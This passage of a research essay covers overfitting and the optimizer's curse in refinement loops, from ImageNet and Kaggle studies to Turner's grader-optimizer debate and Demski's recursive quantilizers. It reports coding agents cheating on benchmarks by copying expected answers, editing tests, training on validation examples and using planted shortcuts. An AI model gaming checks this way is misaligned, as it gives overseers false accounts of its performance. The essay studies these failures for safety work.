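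Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that even the closest version was harder than it looked. Only a few workers had judged each photograph, so some photographs had high acceptance rates partly by luck. The optimizer's curse had therefore also affected the construction of the new test set. Measuring the rates again and correcting for the bias left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained. Overfitting might account for some of the remainder, but so might other differences between the photographs.

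### A hundred and twenty competitions

Competitions on the website Kaggle avoid the problem of matching old data with new. Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into public and private parts, so the private examples are no harder on average. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores decide the winner. Any systematic gap between the two scores suggests overfitting.

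In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores from 120 competitions. Of the competitions they examined most closely, the busiest had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public examples. With the same numbers of submissions and examples, the majority-vote attack would gain about 8 points on a yes-or-no task. In the actual competition, public and private scores were nearly the same, even among the top tenth of submissions.

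In another popular competition, which involved predicting insurance purchases, the public scores of the top submissions were about one point too high. More sensitive statistical tests often found gaps larger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions. Some overfitting probably occurred, then, but its effect was typically less than a point. Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps, all with unusual data, such as a public test set of only 90 examples or a split that wasn't properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

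Unlike a loop that keeps whatever raises the public score, Kaggle contestants also have a reason to avoid overfitting, because they know that the private scores decide the prizes. In a 2014 competition to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team did adjust its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team came first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. That was too low to win the prize, but eighth among nearly 2,000 participants is still a very good result.

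### Why ordinary changes rarely overfit

A researcher can't easily change a model's answer to one chosen photograph, because adding a layer or lowering the learning rate changes many answers at once, in ways the researcher didn't choose. Recht and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may produce too few distinct kinds of model for anyone to find one that fits the test set by luck. Blum and Hardt suggest a second reason, which is that researchers who use a test set only to check for a clear new best are already roughly following the Ladder.

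*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of photographs, whereas independent errors would have given 62%. Two models' scores can differ only through photographs that one gets right and the other gets wrong, so the choice of test photographs favors similar models by similar amounts. On 10,000 photographs, two equally accurate models typically differ in score by about 0.6 percentage points at 62% agreement and 0.4 points at 85%. The top candidates from an automated search for CIFAR-10 models agreed 97.6% of the time, which reduces the typical difference to about 0.15 points.

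Small steps alone don't provide this protection. In the attack that changes one answer at a time, each list agrees with the one before it on 9,999 of 10,000 answers, but the last list agrees with the first on only about half. Similarity limits the total overfitting only if models from the beginning and end of the series still resemble each other. The ImageNet models do, although they range from AlexNet to networks that scored 26 points higher. Mania and colleagues calculate that the measured similarity allows about four times as many models to share a test set safely. If the models also share a large set of easy photographs and make independent mistakes on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million.

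Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, offer an explanation based on forgetting. They represent everything an analyst remembers as a list of numbers, *h*. After receiving an answer *a*, the analyst updates this memory to ψ(*h*, *a*) and chooses the next question from the updated memory alone. The main condition is that, for any two memories *h* and *h*′ and the same answer *a*,

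‖ψ(*h*, *a*) − ψ(*h*′, *a*)‖ ≤ λ‖*h* − *h*′‖,

where the double bars measure distance and λ is less than 1. Each update therefore shrinks the influence of older answers by at least the factor λ, much as ρ shrinks a draft's unusualness in the restoring-pull model. Memory must also have limited precision, so that old answers eventually vanish instead of surviving in distant decimal places, and one answer can move it only so far. Leaving out minor factors, the error after *k* questions is then at most about

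√(*K* · log *k* / *m*),

where *K* is roughly the number of recent answers that still affect the analyst. If memory keeps three decimal places and an answer can move it by at most 1, *K* is about 12 for λ = 0.5, 88 for λ = 0.9 and 1,150 for λ = 0.99. For a fixed λ, asking more questions adds very little error. As λ approaches 1, the bound returns to roughly √(*k*/*m*).

This result is less reassuring about refinement loops than it might seem. Zrnic and Hardt prove that limiting an analyst to the last few questions and answers isn't enough, because the analyst can write older findings into each new question. A refinement loop likewise carries earlier changes forward in its surviving draft. Ana may have forgotten why she added the first chapel, but it is still in the itinerary. Wiping a language model's memory between rounds would not help if the next round starts from the last surviving draft.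 Researchers also keep successful methods for years, so forgetting is probably not the main reason that ImageNet has lasted. However, Zrnic and Hardt did not try to measure λ for real researchers.

### Do AI agents overfit more than people?

AI agents like those in the nanoGPT speedrun can run the whole tuning loop themselves. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents do this for up to several hundred rounds. The eight tasks ranged from predicting incomes to training language models. The agents saw their scores on a validation set (a test set used during development), but not its examples. On all eight tasks, these scores stayed close to those on a separate set that the agents never used.

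The agents did just as well when the researchers told them only whether each model had beaten the previous best. This feedback contains so little information that it puts a mathematical limit on overfitting. In 50 rounds, there are about 14 million ways to arrive at a seventh improvement, so the agent can have at most about 14 million different models at that point. Bertran and colleagues treat these models as fixed in advance, allow for the earlier improvements too, and guarantee that the validation score is off by at most 4.7 points with 5,000 validation examples. On the five classification tasks, it was actually off by between 0 and 1.9 points.

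They also tested whether the agents' methods were simple enough to describe in a few words. A second agent received the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens, but no validation scores. It matched or nearly matched the first agent's result in 38 of 41 cases. Such a short description can't encode the quirks of thousands of validation examples, so most of the improvement must have come from generally useful methods.

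The result changed when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score "at all costs". In several tasks, the researchers also made memorising more rewarding by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 points where the validation score improved, it was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. The agents had often trained their models on the validation examples. *EvilGenie*, a benchmark described in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), similarly lets programming agents copy expected answers into their code or edit the tests. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated on it.

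Hiding the examples doesn't prevent overfitting if there are too few of them. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent designed a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on just 32. The agent tuned its method on six models, while the researchers held out a seventh. Over 34 versions, the error on the six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Almost all of the apparent progress was overfitting, and it happened after far fewer attempts than in a typical Kaggle competition.

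Some apparent overfitting comes from unreliable scoring. Earlier research agents did worse on Kaggle tasks when they searched for longer. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this problem with agents that chose their own validation examples and reported their own scores. These agents reached about the 57th percentile of human contestants after 24 hours and had not improved by 72 hours. When the researchers instead scored every program on the same hidden examples, the agents rose from the 72nd percentile to the 76th over the same period. Choosing the final program with a second hidden set, which the search had never used, made little difference. The earlier decline therefore came mostly from lucky splits and faulty scores rather than from memorising the data.

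In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four coding agents tuned scientific models using only training and validation data. Together they beat the best published result on every benchmark in the study when tested on data they had not seen.

No one has yet given people and agents the same test set and the same number of attempts. With large, hidden test sets, agents seem to overfit about as little as Kaggle contestants do. But agents can make attempts far more easily, and most of the agent experiments were much shorter than the busiest Kaggle competitions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

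### Fresh examples, same mistakes

All of this evidence concerns random errors, such as when a test set happens to contain a few too many photographs that suit one model. A larger test set would reduce these errors. An ordinary change to the training method is about as likely to be helped by them as hurt, and real improvements have often been much larger than the errors. The loop therefore mostly selects for real improvement. Exploiting the errors on purpose requires information about individual answers, which ordinary changes don't contain.

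A judge of plans can make larger, systematic errors, as the essay judges did. Suppose the people who labelled a set of animal photographs called every husky in snow a wolf, and such photographs make up 2% of the set. A model that learns to make the same mistake gains two points. It will keep that gain on a new test set labelled by the same people, and on the private half of a Kaggle test set. The studies of ImageNet and Kaggle could detect scores that were too high by luck, but not scores that were too high because the old and new labels share the same mistakes.

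Rita's failure to notice stairs is an error of this kind. Showing her a hundred new itineraries would not correct it. Ana needs no hidden information to exploit it, because adding a clifftop chapel is an ordinary change.

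## Can an agent steer its own refinement away from plans that fool it?

Ana exploits Rita's blind spot without either of them realizing it. A planner that judges its own plans might do better, since it has nothing to gain from fooling itself. Turner argued that an agent that really cares about a goal will choose what to think about and avoid lines of thought it expects to mislead it. In 2022, Turner wrote a refinement loop for such an agent in pseudocode (a program sketched for human readers).

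### Turner's planning loop

The agent's goal is to make diamonds, which is much simpler than anything people want. Its *world model* predicts what would happen if it carried out a plan, and its *diamond shard* scores the prediction. A shard, in Turner's usage, is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, like a craving for sweets that starts at the sight of them. The program works as follows:

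1. Start with an empty plan, which is to do nothing.
2. Predict the plan's consequences, let the diamond shard score them, and record the score.
3. Generate five modifications of the current plan.
4. Take the modifications one at a time, predicting and scoring the consequences of each modified plan.
5. As soon as one scores higher than the recorded score, adopt it, record its score and go back to step 3.
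6. If none of the five scores higher, carry out the plan. Stop if that finishes the job, and otherwise go back to step 3.

This is what Turner's comments in the code describe, but the code itself has two mistakes. It predicts the consequences of the old plan where it should use the modified one, so no modification could beat the old plan. And after an improvement, it moves on to the next of the five modifications instead of generating new ones. Turner called the code preliminary, thought it left a lot out, and expected a real agent to do many of these things at once.

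The loop tries five proposals per round and has no limit on the number of rounds, but it can end early because it stops when all five proposals in a round fail. In the earlier example with 100 bits, a program that started with 50 right bits, flipped bits blindly and gave up after five failures in a row would typically stop with about 62 right. If it gave up only after fifty failures in a row, it would typically reach 98. A competent generator also makes the loop run longer. If half of its proposals were improvements, no matter how much the plan had already improved, the agent would make 31 changes on average before stopping.

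### Why the agent would avoid fooling itself

*Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, an essay by Turner and Baker, compares two schoolchildren. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about how hard his mother thinks he is working. As the second child gets cleverer, he looks for anything that will raise her opinion of him, whether or not it involves work. The first child has no reason to look for such tricks.

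Turner calls the second child a *grader-optimizer*, an agent whose main aim is a high score from some evaluator. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun uses an evaluator but isn't a grader-optimizer, because their aim is to have fun. But a person whose only goal was to find the plan they would rate as most fun would happily accept one that tricked them into a high rating. The first person will sometimes overrate a plan by accident, while the second is looking for the plan they would overrate the most.

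The agent can also predict the effects of thinking about something. Turner's example is a plan to imagine, in detail, a superintelligence so persuasive that it convinces the agent to build it. The agent might give this plan an enormous score if it thought the plan through. But it can predict that doing so would lead to few diamonds, so it thinks about better ways to make diamonds instead. Step 4 of the pseudocode allows for this, because a plan can itself be a plan to think about something or to run a different kind of search.

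Foster took the idea further by suggesting that an agent should ask what would happen if it generated plans by a particular method. If the method were exhaustive search, the agent would expect to end up with a plan that fools its evaluator, so it would reject the method. Vivek Hebbar, another participant in these discussions, argued similarly that an evaluator can infer that it must badly overrate some plans, even if it can't name one. It can therefore give a low score to the plan of searching widely for the plan it rates highest. This is a stronger defence than spotting individual plans that would fool the agent, because the agent doesn't need to know which plans those are.

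Training is another reason for optimism. If the agent was rewarded in training for reaching diamonds, its generator should have learned to propose ways of reaching them. Turner would expect a proposal like "study how the evaluator works" only from an agent rewarded for high scores.

### Drift that looks like progress

Suppose Ana stops asking Rita and scores the itineraries herself. She wants her parents to enjoy their holiday and doesn't care about the scores, but she forgets about the stairs, just as Rita did. Each clifftop chapel still looks like an improvement, so after forty rounds her father has about four thousand steps to climb. Ana never looked for an error, and she had no reason to expect any one swap to mislead her. Good motives may well keep an agent from imagining persuasive superintelligences, but they don't limit how many small accidental errors can build up over many rounds.

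Ana would have to notice the drift. Comparing each draft with the previous one wouldn't help much, because a single swap changes so little. Comparing the latest draft with the first would show her that the beach and the botanical garden were gone. But a much better week would also differ a lot from the first draft, so she would still have to judge whether the changes were good, and she would do so without thinking of the stairs.

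A check for drift is therefore another evaluator, with errors of its own. Its value depends partly on what Ana does when it flags a swap. Suppose it has an independent 90% chance of catching each harmful swap. If Ana discards the swaps it catches and carries on, harmful swaps get through a tenth as often, but a long enough loop can still collect all of them. If she stops and starts again after a single flag, the chance that 35 harmful swaps in a row get through is 10^−35. Neither approach works if the check misses the same flaw Ana does, because it will pass the 35th staircase as readily as the first.

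Foster's question about methods avoids some of this trouble, because the agent can answer it once, before the search begins. The loop then can't select for answers that exploit the agent's mistakes. Ana could decide at the outset to stop after ten rounds because long series of swaps tend to go wrong, even if she had never thought of stairs. She would need a rough idea of how many rounds are safe, though, and by stopping early she would miss some real improvements.

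What an agent gives up by stopping early matters if other planners don't stop. Dai argued that an AI that refrains from looking for the highest-scoring plan would lose a fair contest against one that doesn't. Turner thought the opposite, because an exhaustive search wastes effort on terrible plans and on making the evaluator safe against them. This is a good argument about exhaustive search, but a refinement loop spends very little effort on terrible plans, so an agent that cut its own loop short could well fall behind those that kept refining.

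### Is there still a grader inside?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Turner's real objection was to simple graders. Such a grader never learns, ignores warning signs such as a plan seeming "sketchy", and must evaluate an enormous range of plans. A better grader could avoid many of these problems.

Byrnes also argued that Turner had hidden the conflict without resolving it. Suppose a programmer trains an AI to want diamonds, but the AI's concept of a diamond also includes a convincing imitation. If the AI fills a warehouse with imitations, the programmer will think the AI has exploited an error, but the AI will think it has found a clever way to make more diamonds and will see no reason to avoid the plan.

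Turner had replied to a similar point that different values are not errors. A child who likes mocha isn't looking for mistakes in a parent's preference for latte. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help the programmer, because if each revision substitutes a few more imitations, the loop will still end with a warehouse full of them. After more discussion with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to unclear writing and added the definition of a grader-optimizer given above.

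Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked why the pseudocode didn't describe a grader-optimizer too, since as far as Shah could tell, it generated modifications only to find ones that the diamond shard would score highly. Turner compared the loop with gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce its error a little. Gradient descent doesn't reliably find the lowest possible error. For example, a small language model can reach a lower error by learning from a larger model than by training directly on the same kind of text. Turner argued that a loop of local improvements is likewise very different from a search for the highest score anywhere.

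But a loop can do harm without finding the highest score. PGD also improves its score through small local steps, and it fools ordinary image classifiers almost every time, whether or not it finds the worst possible image.

Turner admitted to having no satisfactory definition that separates the pseudocode from a grader-optimizer. Turner's better argument was that nobody can swap an agent's evaluator and leave the rest of the agent unchanged, because the experience that shapes the evaluator also shapes the plan generator. For example, an animal-welfare activist and a businessman not only judge plans differently but also think of different plans. Shah agreed with most of this but didn't see why it made one design safer than the other.

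Shah thinks the same precautions would help with both designs. The evaluator should know how the planner arrived at a plan, and it should become more capable as the planner does. It should also judge plans by its current beliefs, since an evaluator that predicts its own future verdict will approve of plans to manipulate it. Finally, the planner should stick to plans similar to those the evaluator has experience with. A refinement loop makes this last precaution hard to follow, because a series of familiar-looking edits can add up to an unfamiliar plan.

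### Does getting smarter bring the curse back?

Turner also wrote an imaginary dialogue with Nate Soares of MIRI, in which Soares objects that getting smarter looks a lot like implicitly considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. Turner answers that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become "smart" in a way that makes it delude itself, and will refuse any upgrade it expects to do this. The imaginary Soares replies that the AI then has its own alignment problem, because it must ensure that its successors share its goal. Turner accepts this but expects the AI to have advantages that people lack.

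In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner's story of how training might produce such an AI, the AI could set up tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself if its values began to change. Shah was less confident about self-improvement and suspected that several people would destroy themselves if they could edit their own brains.

These safeguards protect the agent's values, but a plan can drift while the values stay the same. Ana cares as much about her parents in the fortieth round as in the first, so a tripwire on her motives would never go off. Turner's argument also covers only changes the agent *knows* will lead it away from diamonds.

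The real Soares made a different criticism in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. Training an AI around diamonds might give it many related goals, such as having glittering things or being near diamonds. When it later reflected on these goals and resolved their conflicts, it might decide to fill the universe with something other than diamond. Turner asked why a strong diamond shard wouldn't reject that plan, since it leads to no diamonds.

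For this to work, the agent must predict the plan's results correctly. In the pseudocode, the diamond shard evaluates only the world model's prediction of those results. If the world model slightly overestimates how many diamonds certain kinds of change would produce, the loop will favour those changes, and after enough rounds the prediction may contain far more diamonds than the plan would really produce. Because the shard favours plans that are predicted to produce diamonds, it would then approve the plan.

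Greater intelligence could make this problem better or worse. A better world model has fewer errors that can accumulate over the loop, but a better generator finds higher-scoring changes more often, so the loop runs longer.

### What reasoning models do

Reasoning models are language models that learn to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they reconsider as they go. *ReFIne* (2025) measured the share of reasoning blocks that began with a cue such as "Wait" or "Hmm". It was 8–12% for ordinary versions of the models and 10–14% for versions trained to write out a plan first, so having a plan didn't stop them from reconsidering. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorts reasoning steps into 17 types, including proposing a strategy and changing it after reflection.

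However, *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most reflections confirmed what the model had already concluded and improved its results only marginally. This suggests that these models' written reasoning is usually far from a long series of selected revisions, and that the models are not very good at catching their own mistakes.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures of reflection on an open-ended task. It examines whether a model's second attempt repeats the same type of mistake more often than chance would predict. If it does, that would be a serious weakness for a self-steering agent, because the agent's check would tend to miss the same things as its first attempt.

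Models are better at noticing when they are exploiting a scoring error. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, then examined what agents wrote about their work in 681 runs where they had cheated by using a shortcut.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Named the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy | 291 | 43% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 17% |
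| Discussed only overfitting or whether the result would generalise | 225 | 33% |
| Showed no awareness, or wrote nothing usable | 52 | 8% |

These figures leave out any agent that noticed a shortcut and decided not to use it, but cheating was common. In a comparison of two kinds of agent software, GPT-5.4 cheated in 51% of runs with one and 58% with the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 71% and 67%. Agents often failed to avoid an error even after noticing it.

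Turner could reply that these agents were trying to score well and may never have cared about the underlying task. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) partly supports this reply. In its programming tasks, models began to cheat visibly only once they showed a measurable understanding of how the scoring differed from the real goal. Safety training could partly suppress the cheating without removing that understanding. An agent needs much the same knowledge to avoid an evaluator's errors as to exploit them, so its motives matter.

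However, current training may give models the wrong motives. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests, but does not claim to show, that rewarding models only for correct final answers encourages them to guess and check. The reward is the same whether a model derives an answer or finds it by trial and error. If so, the generators in today's models have learned from graders, and Turner's expectation that an agent would rarely propose exploits may not apply to these models.

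The translation experiments by Xu and colleagues come closer to testing whether an agent fools itself. The models increasingly overrated their own work, though they had no obvious incentive to inflate their scores. But nobody had warned them about drift or let them choose when to stop. In a fairer test of Turner's defence, researchers would explain the optimizer's curse to a model, let it decide how long to keep revising, and have people compare the results with those of a long loop it couldn't stop.

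Even if an agent stops at the right time, other software can prompt it to keep going, as happened to Fable 5 in Fulcrum's speedrun.

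## Which limits on a search still hold when it is repeated?

Because other software can restart a loop that an agent has stopped, designers may prefer to limit the search from outside. They could cap the candidates per round, the total number of evaluations or the number of rounds. They could also periodically restart the loop from scratch, restrict how far the finished plan may depart from the trusted distribution, or have the plan reviewed by someone who took no part in the search. Some of these limits hold up much better than others when the search is repeated.

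### One in a billion

Suppose Ana would write a harmful week once in a billion tries if nobody selected among her drafts, whether she wrote it in one go or revised it for twenty rounds. If she writes five weeks and Rita picks one, the chance that Rita's pick is harmful is at most five in a billion, however badly she judges.

Now suppose they run twenty dependent rounds with five drafts in each. Each of the first five drafts could lead to five revisions, each of those to five more, and so on, so after twenty rounds the tree has 5^20 ends, or about 10^14. Each end is a week that Ana might have reached without any selection, so on average about 95,000 of them are harmful. Ana writes only 100 drafts, but Rita's choices decide which end she reaches. If Rita's mistakes lead toward the harmful ones, the low baseline no longer protects the parents. After twelve rounds, the guarantee only keeps the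 chance of harm below about 24%, and after thirteen it sets no limit.

| How Ana and Rita work | Most that selection can multiply the risk | Guaranteed limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| One round of 5 drafts | 5 | 1 in 200 million |
| One round of 100 drafts | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Five separate runs of four rounds of 5, then the best of the five results | 3,125 | 1 in 320,000 |
| One run of twenty rounds of 5 | about 10^14 | None |

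### Caps on the search

A cap of five candidates per round is compatible with both the first and last rows of the table. The cap reduces the loop's ability only slightly, because running more rounds can make up for considering few candidates in each.

The last three rows all use 100 drafts, so a cap on total evaluations doesn't determine the risk either. How Ana divides the drafts into rounds matters more. In the worst case, the risk multiplies fastest with three drafts per round, though the KL ceiling, which is an average, was highest with five. A designer who couldn't control the division would have to stop the search at 56 evaluations to keep any guarantee. That would rule out nearly all the program searches described earlier, since even AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples.

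Capping the number of dependent rounds works better, because the risk grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The risk stays below one in a million for up to four rounds with five drafts each, or up to nine rounds with two drafts each. A cap might sacrifice little improvement when editing essays, where most gains came early, but it would sacrifice a lot in the nanoGPT speedrun, where Fable 5 kept making progress for days.

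Rounds can also be hard to count. A single candidate program may contain a numerical search with thousands of steps. Ana may stop after four rounds, then open the same document next month and do four more. A cap on rounds protects her parents only if it covers every scored choice since the last unselected draft. All these figures also assume that Rita only picks among drafts. If she comments as well, a comment can make a change far more likely than choosing among five drafts can.

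### Starting again

When the search restarts, risk adds across runs instead of compounding. In the third row of the table, each run of four rounds has its own small risk, and the risk from choosing among five runs is at most the sum of those five risks.

Restarting a search can make its best result much worse. In the 100-bit string example, a single run of about 450 flips typically gets every bit right. If the program instead starts from a new random string every 50 flips, it completes nine runs in the same number of flips, and the best of them has about 76 bits right. The effect of restarting varies more on real tasks. On Oved and colleagues' scheduling task, frequent restarts would have helped OpenEvolve and hurt EvoX.

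Restarting a search keeps optimization from accumulating only if nothing from the old run carries over. FunSearch's restarted islands don't meet this condition, because they begin with good programs from other islands.

### Limiting the finished plan

A designer could also limit only the result of the search, regardless of how the search works. If the whole procedure is at most 1,000 times as likely to end at any given week as Ana would be to write that week unselected, the risk of a harmful week is at most one in a million, whether the search runs for twenty rounds or twenty thousand. This is the quantilizer guarantee applied once to the whole search. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* similarly covers the selection of a whole policy for an agent that acts in many steps, and shows that this policy can always be one that considers only the current state.

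The limit is hard to enforce, because Rita can't tell from a finished itinerary how likely the loop was to produce it. One solution is to use the loop's final plan only as a guide for choosing among other drafts. A friend with Ana's habits, who has seen none of the revisions, could write 1,000 plans for the week, and Rita could book the one most like the loop's final plan. Even if the loop has exploited every mistake Rita makes, the plan she books is still one of 1,000 drafts written without any selection. With a language model, a fresh copy could take the friend's place. The method gives up much of what the loop achieved, because the booked plan can't be better than the best of 1,000 first drafts.

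Many methods limit an average of the ratios instead of the highest one. This protects much less against a rare disaster, as the one-in-a-billion example shows.

| What must not exceed 1,000 | Highest possible risk of a harmful week |
|---|---|
| The ratio for every possible week | 1 in a million |
| The mean ratio over the weeks that the search selects | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The geometric mean of those ratios, which is a KL divergence of 6.9 nats | About 36% |

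A KL limit allows such large changes in probability because it restricts only the average logarithm of the probability ratios. Making the harmful week hundreds of millions of times more likely adds only about 20 nats when that week occurs, and ordinary weeks bring the average down.

The middle row follows from a theorem by Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. If the trusted distribution has a risk κ and the mean ratio is *C*, selection can change the risk by at most

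√((*C* − 1) · κ · (1 − κ)).

The theorem applies no matter how the procedure produces its plans, so it would cover a refinement loop if someone showed that the loop's mean ratio stays low. The rest of the paper's analysis assumes independent drafts. The paper suggests that repeated steering toward high scores could amplify errors more, but it does not test this.

A limit on how much of the text changes is easier to check. Ana might have to keep at least four of the seven days in her first draft. Repeated small edits couldn't exceed this limit, just as PGD's repeated steps couldn't exceed its limit on each pixel. But PGD still fooled ordinary classifiers within its limit, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effects. Wahi points out that one new line in a model's instructions can change its behaviour substantially, while a long addition may do very little.

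A rule against improbable plans has a different weakness, which is that a strange plan can be just as probable as an ordinary one. Suppose a week has 14 half-days and Ana has 20 equally likely ideas for each. Every possible week then has the same probability, about one in 1.6 × 10^18, including a week of clifftop chapels. That week is unusual because of its number of chapels, and a checker would have to think to count them.

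### A reviewer from outside the loop

Suppose Ana's cousin Marta, a physiotherapist, reads the finished itinerary and misses one harmful week in a hundred. More rounds between Ana and Rita don't by themselves make Marta easier to fool, because Ana and Rita never choose a revision for its effect on her. But if Marta also overlooks stairs, every staircase that gets past Rita gets past her too. Zhou's three judges had a similar overlap, missing many of the same wrong answers. Marta's error rate therefore has to be measured on weeks like those the loop produces.

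Even a reviewer with independent errors can't make a loop safe if nearly every run ends badly. Suppose Marta approves 90% of good weeks and 1% of harmful ones, and Ana starts over from scratch after each rejection. If half of the runs end in a harmful week, about 1% of the weeks Marta approves are harmful, but if 99% of the runs do, about half of the weeks she approves are harmful.

If Ana instead revises a rejected week until Marta accepts it, Marta becomes part of the revision loop. Offering Marta the next draft week on Rita's list is also risky, because the result is the same as if Marta had screened all the drafts first and Rita had then picked her favourite from those that passed.

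Wachi and colleagues studied this arrangement with a safety filter in Marta's place. In their simulation, the filter correctly passed 39% of the drafts, wrongly passed 1% that were unsafe, and rejected the rest. The unsafe drafts that passed had lower true quality on average, but their scores varied much more. With a single draft, 2.3% of the results were unsafe. With 8,192 drafts, the filter was just as accurate, but 99.96% of the results were unsafe because the few unsafe drafts it passed had the highest scores.

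The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues had a model answer 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, 256 times each. Llama Guard, a safety filter, screened the answers, and a reward model (a program trained to score answers) picked one of those that passed. With a reward model called Beaver, the share of picks that a separate classifier judged unsafe rose from 9.1% with one answer per prompt to 13.4% with 256. With another reward model, Skywork, it fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter were the same both times, so whether a filter remains effective in a wider search depends partly on how the reward model ranks the unsafe answers that the filter lets through.

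### Demski's chain of quantilizers

Abram Demski ran into the problem of repetition while designing an AI that would improve its own standards for judging. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, people supply a safe distribution of question-answering systems and a rule for scoring them, and a quantilizer picks from the top-scoring fraction *q*. One of the picked systems is then asked for a better scoring rule and another for a better safe distribution, and the quantilizer picks again using their answers.

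Each stage can multiply the risk of catastrophe by up to 1/*q*, and Demski noted that repeating the step makes the bound worse and worse "until we have no bound at all". If a stage also happened to pick a bad scoring rule at random, the next stage would use it to make bad choices. Later rules would come from those choices, and nothing would correct the drift.

Demski suggested several repairs:

- Each stage should sample systems close to the current one. It is then enough that catastrophic changes are rare near a good system.
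- Each stage should improve on the earlier ones, perhaps in several respects at once, and the process should stop when it can't.
- The risk of catastrophe should fall sharply from one stage to the next, perhaps by half.

The last of these would limit the total risk of even an endless chain. If the first stage has a risk of one in a million and each later stage has half the risk of the one before, the total stays below two in a million. But earlier systems would have to estimate the risk of later ones, and Demski warned that a single bad estimate could be catastrophic.

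Sampling close to the current system does not stop a long chain of revisions from ending somewhere bad. Even if, at every draft, almost no single swap could turn a pleasant week into a dreadful one, forty swaps could still add four thousand steps to the week Ana is planning. Her father would manage the first few hundred extra steps, be tired after a thousand and hate the holiday by the end, though no one swap ruined it. The assumption also covers only swaps made to a good plan. By the thirtieth round Ana is revising a plan that is already bad, and many of the plans close to it are bad too. Limiting the distance from the first draft, rather than from the latest one, would stop this.

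Some small changes also have delayed effects. Demski gives the example of a system that is almost identical to its predecessor but would change its scoring rule to prefer the opposite values. One remedy is to compare the systems' answers, then the answers of the systems they would choose, and so on. But each extra generation makes suitable systems harder to sample.

Ana's loop already meets the requirement to improve, as measured by Rita's marks, which rise every round. Requiring improvement in several respects would help only if one of them were the number of stairs.

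In the comments, Rohin Shah preferred methods whose failures people can notice and fix. For example, an AI could act only in situations on an approved list, which people would lengthen over time, and otherwise fall back on a safe default. If the list is too short, the AI fails at its task, but visibly and fairly harmlessly. Demski objected more generally to safety arguments that rely on many steps each being "probably fine". If twenty steps each have an independent 95% chance of being fine, the chance that all twenty are fine is about 36%.

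### The price in usefulness

Replying to Turner in another discussion, Shah argued that any AI that helps people do difficult things must act on plans that are very strongly selected, however it thinks. Considering only two or three plans doesn't make the AI safe, because some earlier process must have made those few plans good, and designers then have to ask what that process selected for.

A limit on the probability ratio sets an exact trade-off between preventing harm and finding good plans. If the generator produces a harmful plan once in a billion tries, keeping the search's risk below one in a million means the ratio can't exceed 1,000. The same limit applies to good plans, so the search can reliably find one only if the generator already produces them at least about once in a thousand tries. If one in a hundred of Ana's weeks would delight her parents, 500 drafts have a 99.3% chance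 of including one, and the risk of harm stays below one in two million, so the limit barely reduces her chance of getting a good week. But if only one week in a trillion would be good enough, a ratio high enough to make finding one likely would also remove the guarantee against harm.

People have most reason to use refinement loops in the second case, where good plans are rare. Training can turn this into the first case by making good plans common, which is roughly what happens when a model learns to write good programs in one go. The training then supplies the selection Shah described, which a ratio measured from the trained model doesn't include. If the training also made harmful plans more common, the one-in-a-billion baseline no longer holds.

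### Can a limit block errors more than good plans?

A ratio limit applies equally to a superb week and a harmful one if both are equally rare. Several recent methods are meant to get better results from an imperfect evaluator, but all were designed for choosing among independent answers, not for refinement loops.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the amount of searching from the strength of selection. Their method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives no weight to answers that score below a calculated cutoff. Above the cutoff, an answer's weight rises linearly with its score. No answer can therefore become more than about *R*/β times as likely as it was under the original model, where *R* is the highest possible score and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from that model. With a KL penalty, the weight rises exponentially instead, so an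 answer can become about e^(*R*/β) times as likely. If *R*/β is 10, the two limits are roughly 10 times and 22,000 times.

Huang and colleagues had a small language model write up to 8,192 answers to each school mathematics question and tried four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer.

| Reward model, from smallest to largest | Highest-scored answer | With the limit |
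|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The limit prevented a clear loss with OASST, but made no difference beyond the margin of error with the two largest reward models. The comparison somewhat favours the limit, because the researchers reported the best setting of β for each case.

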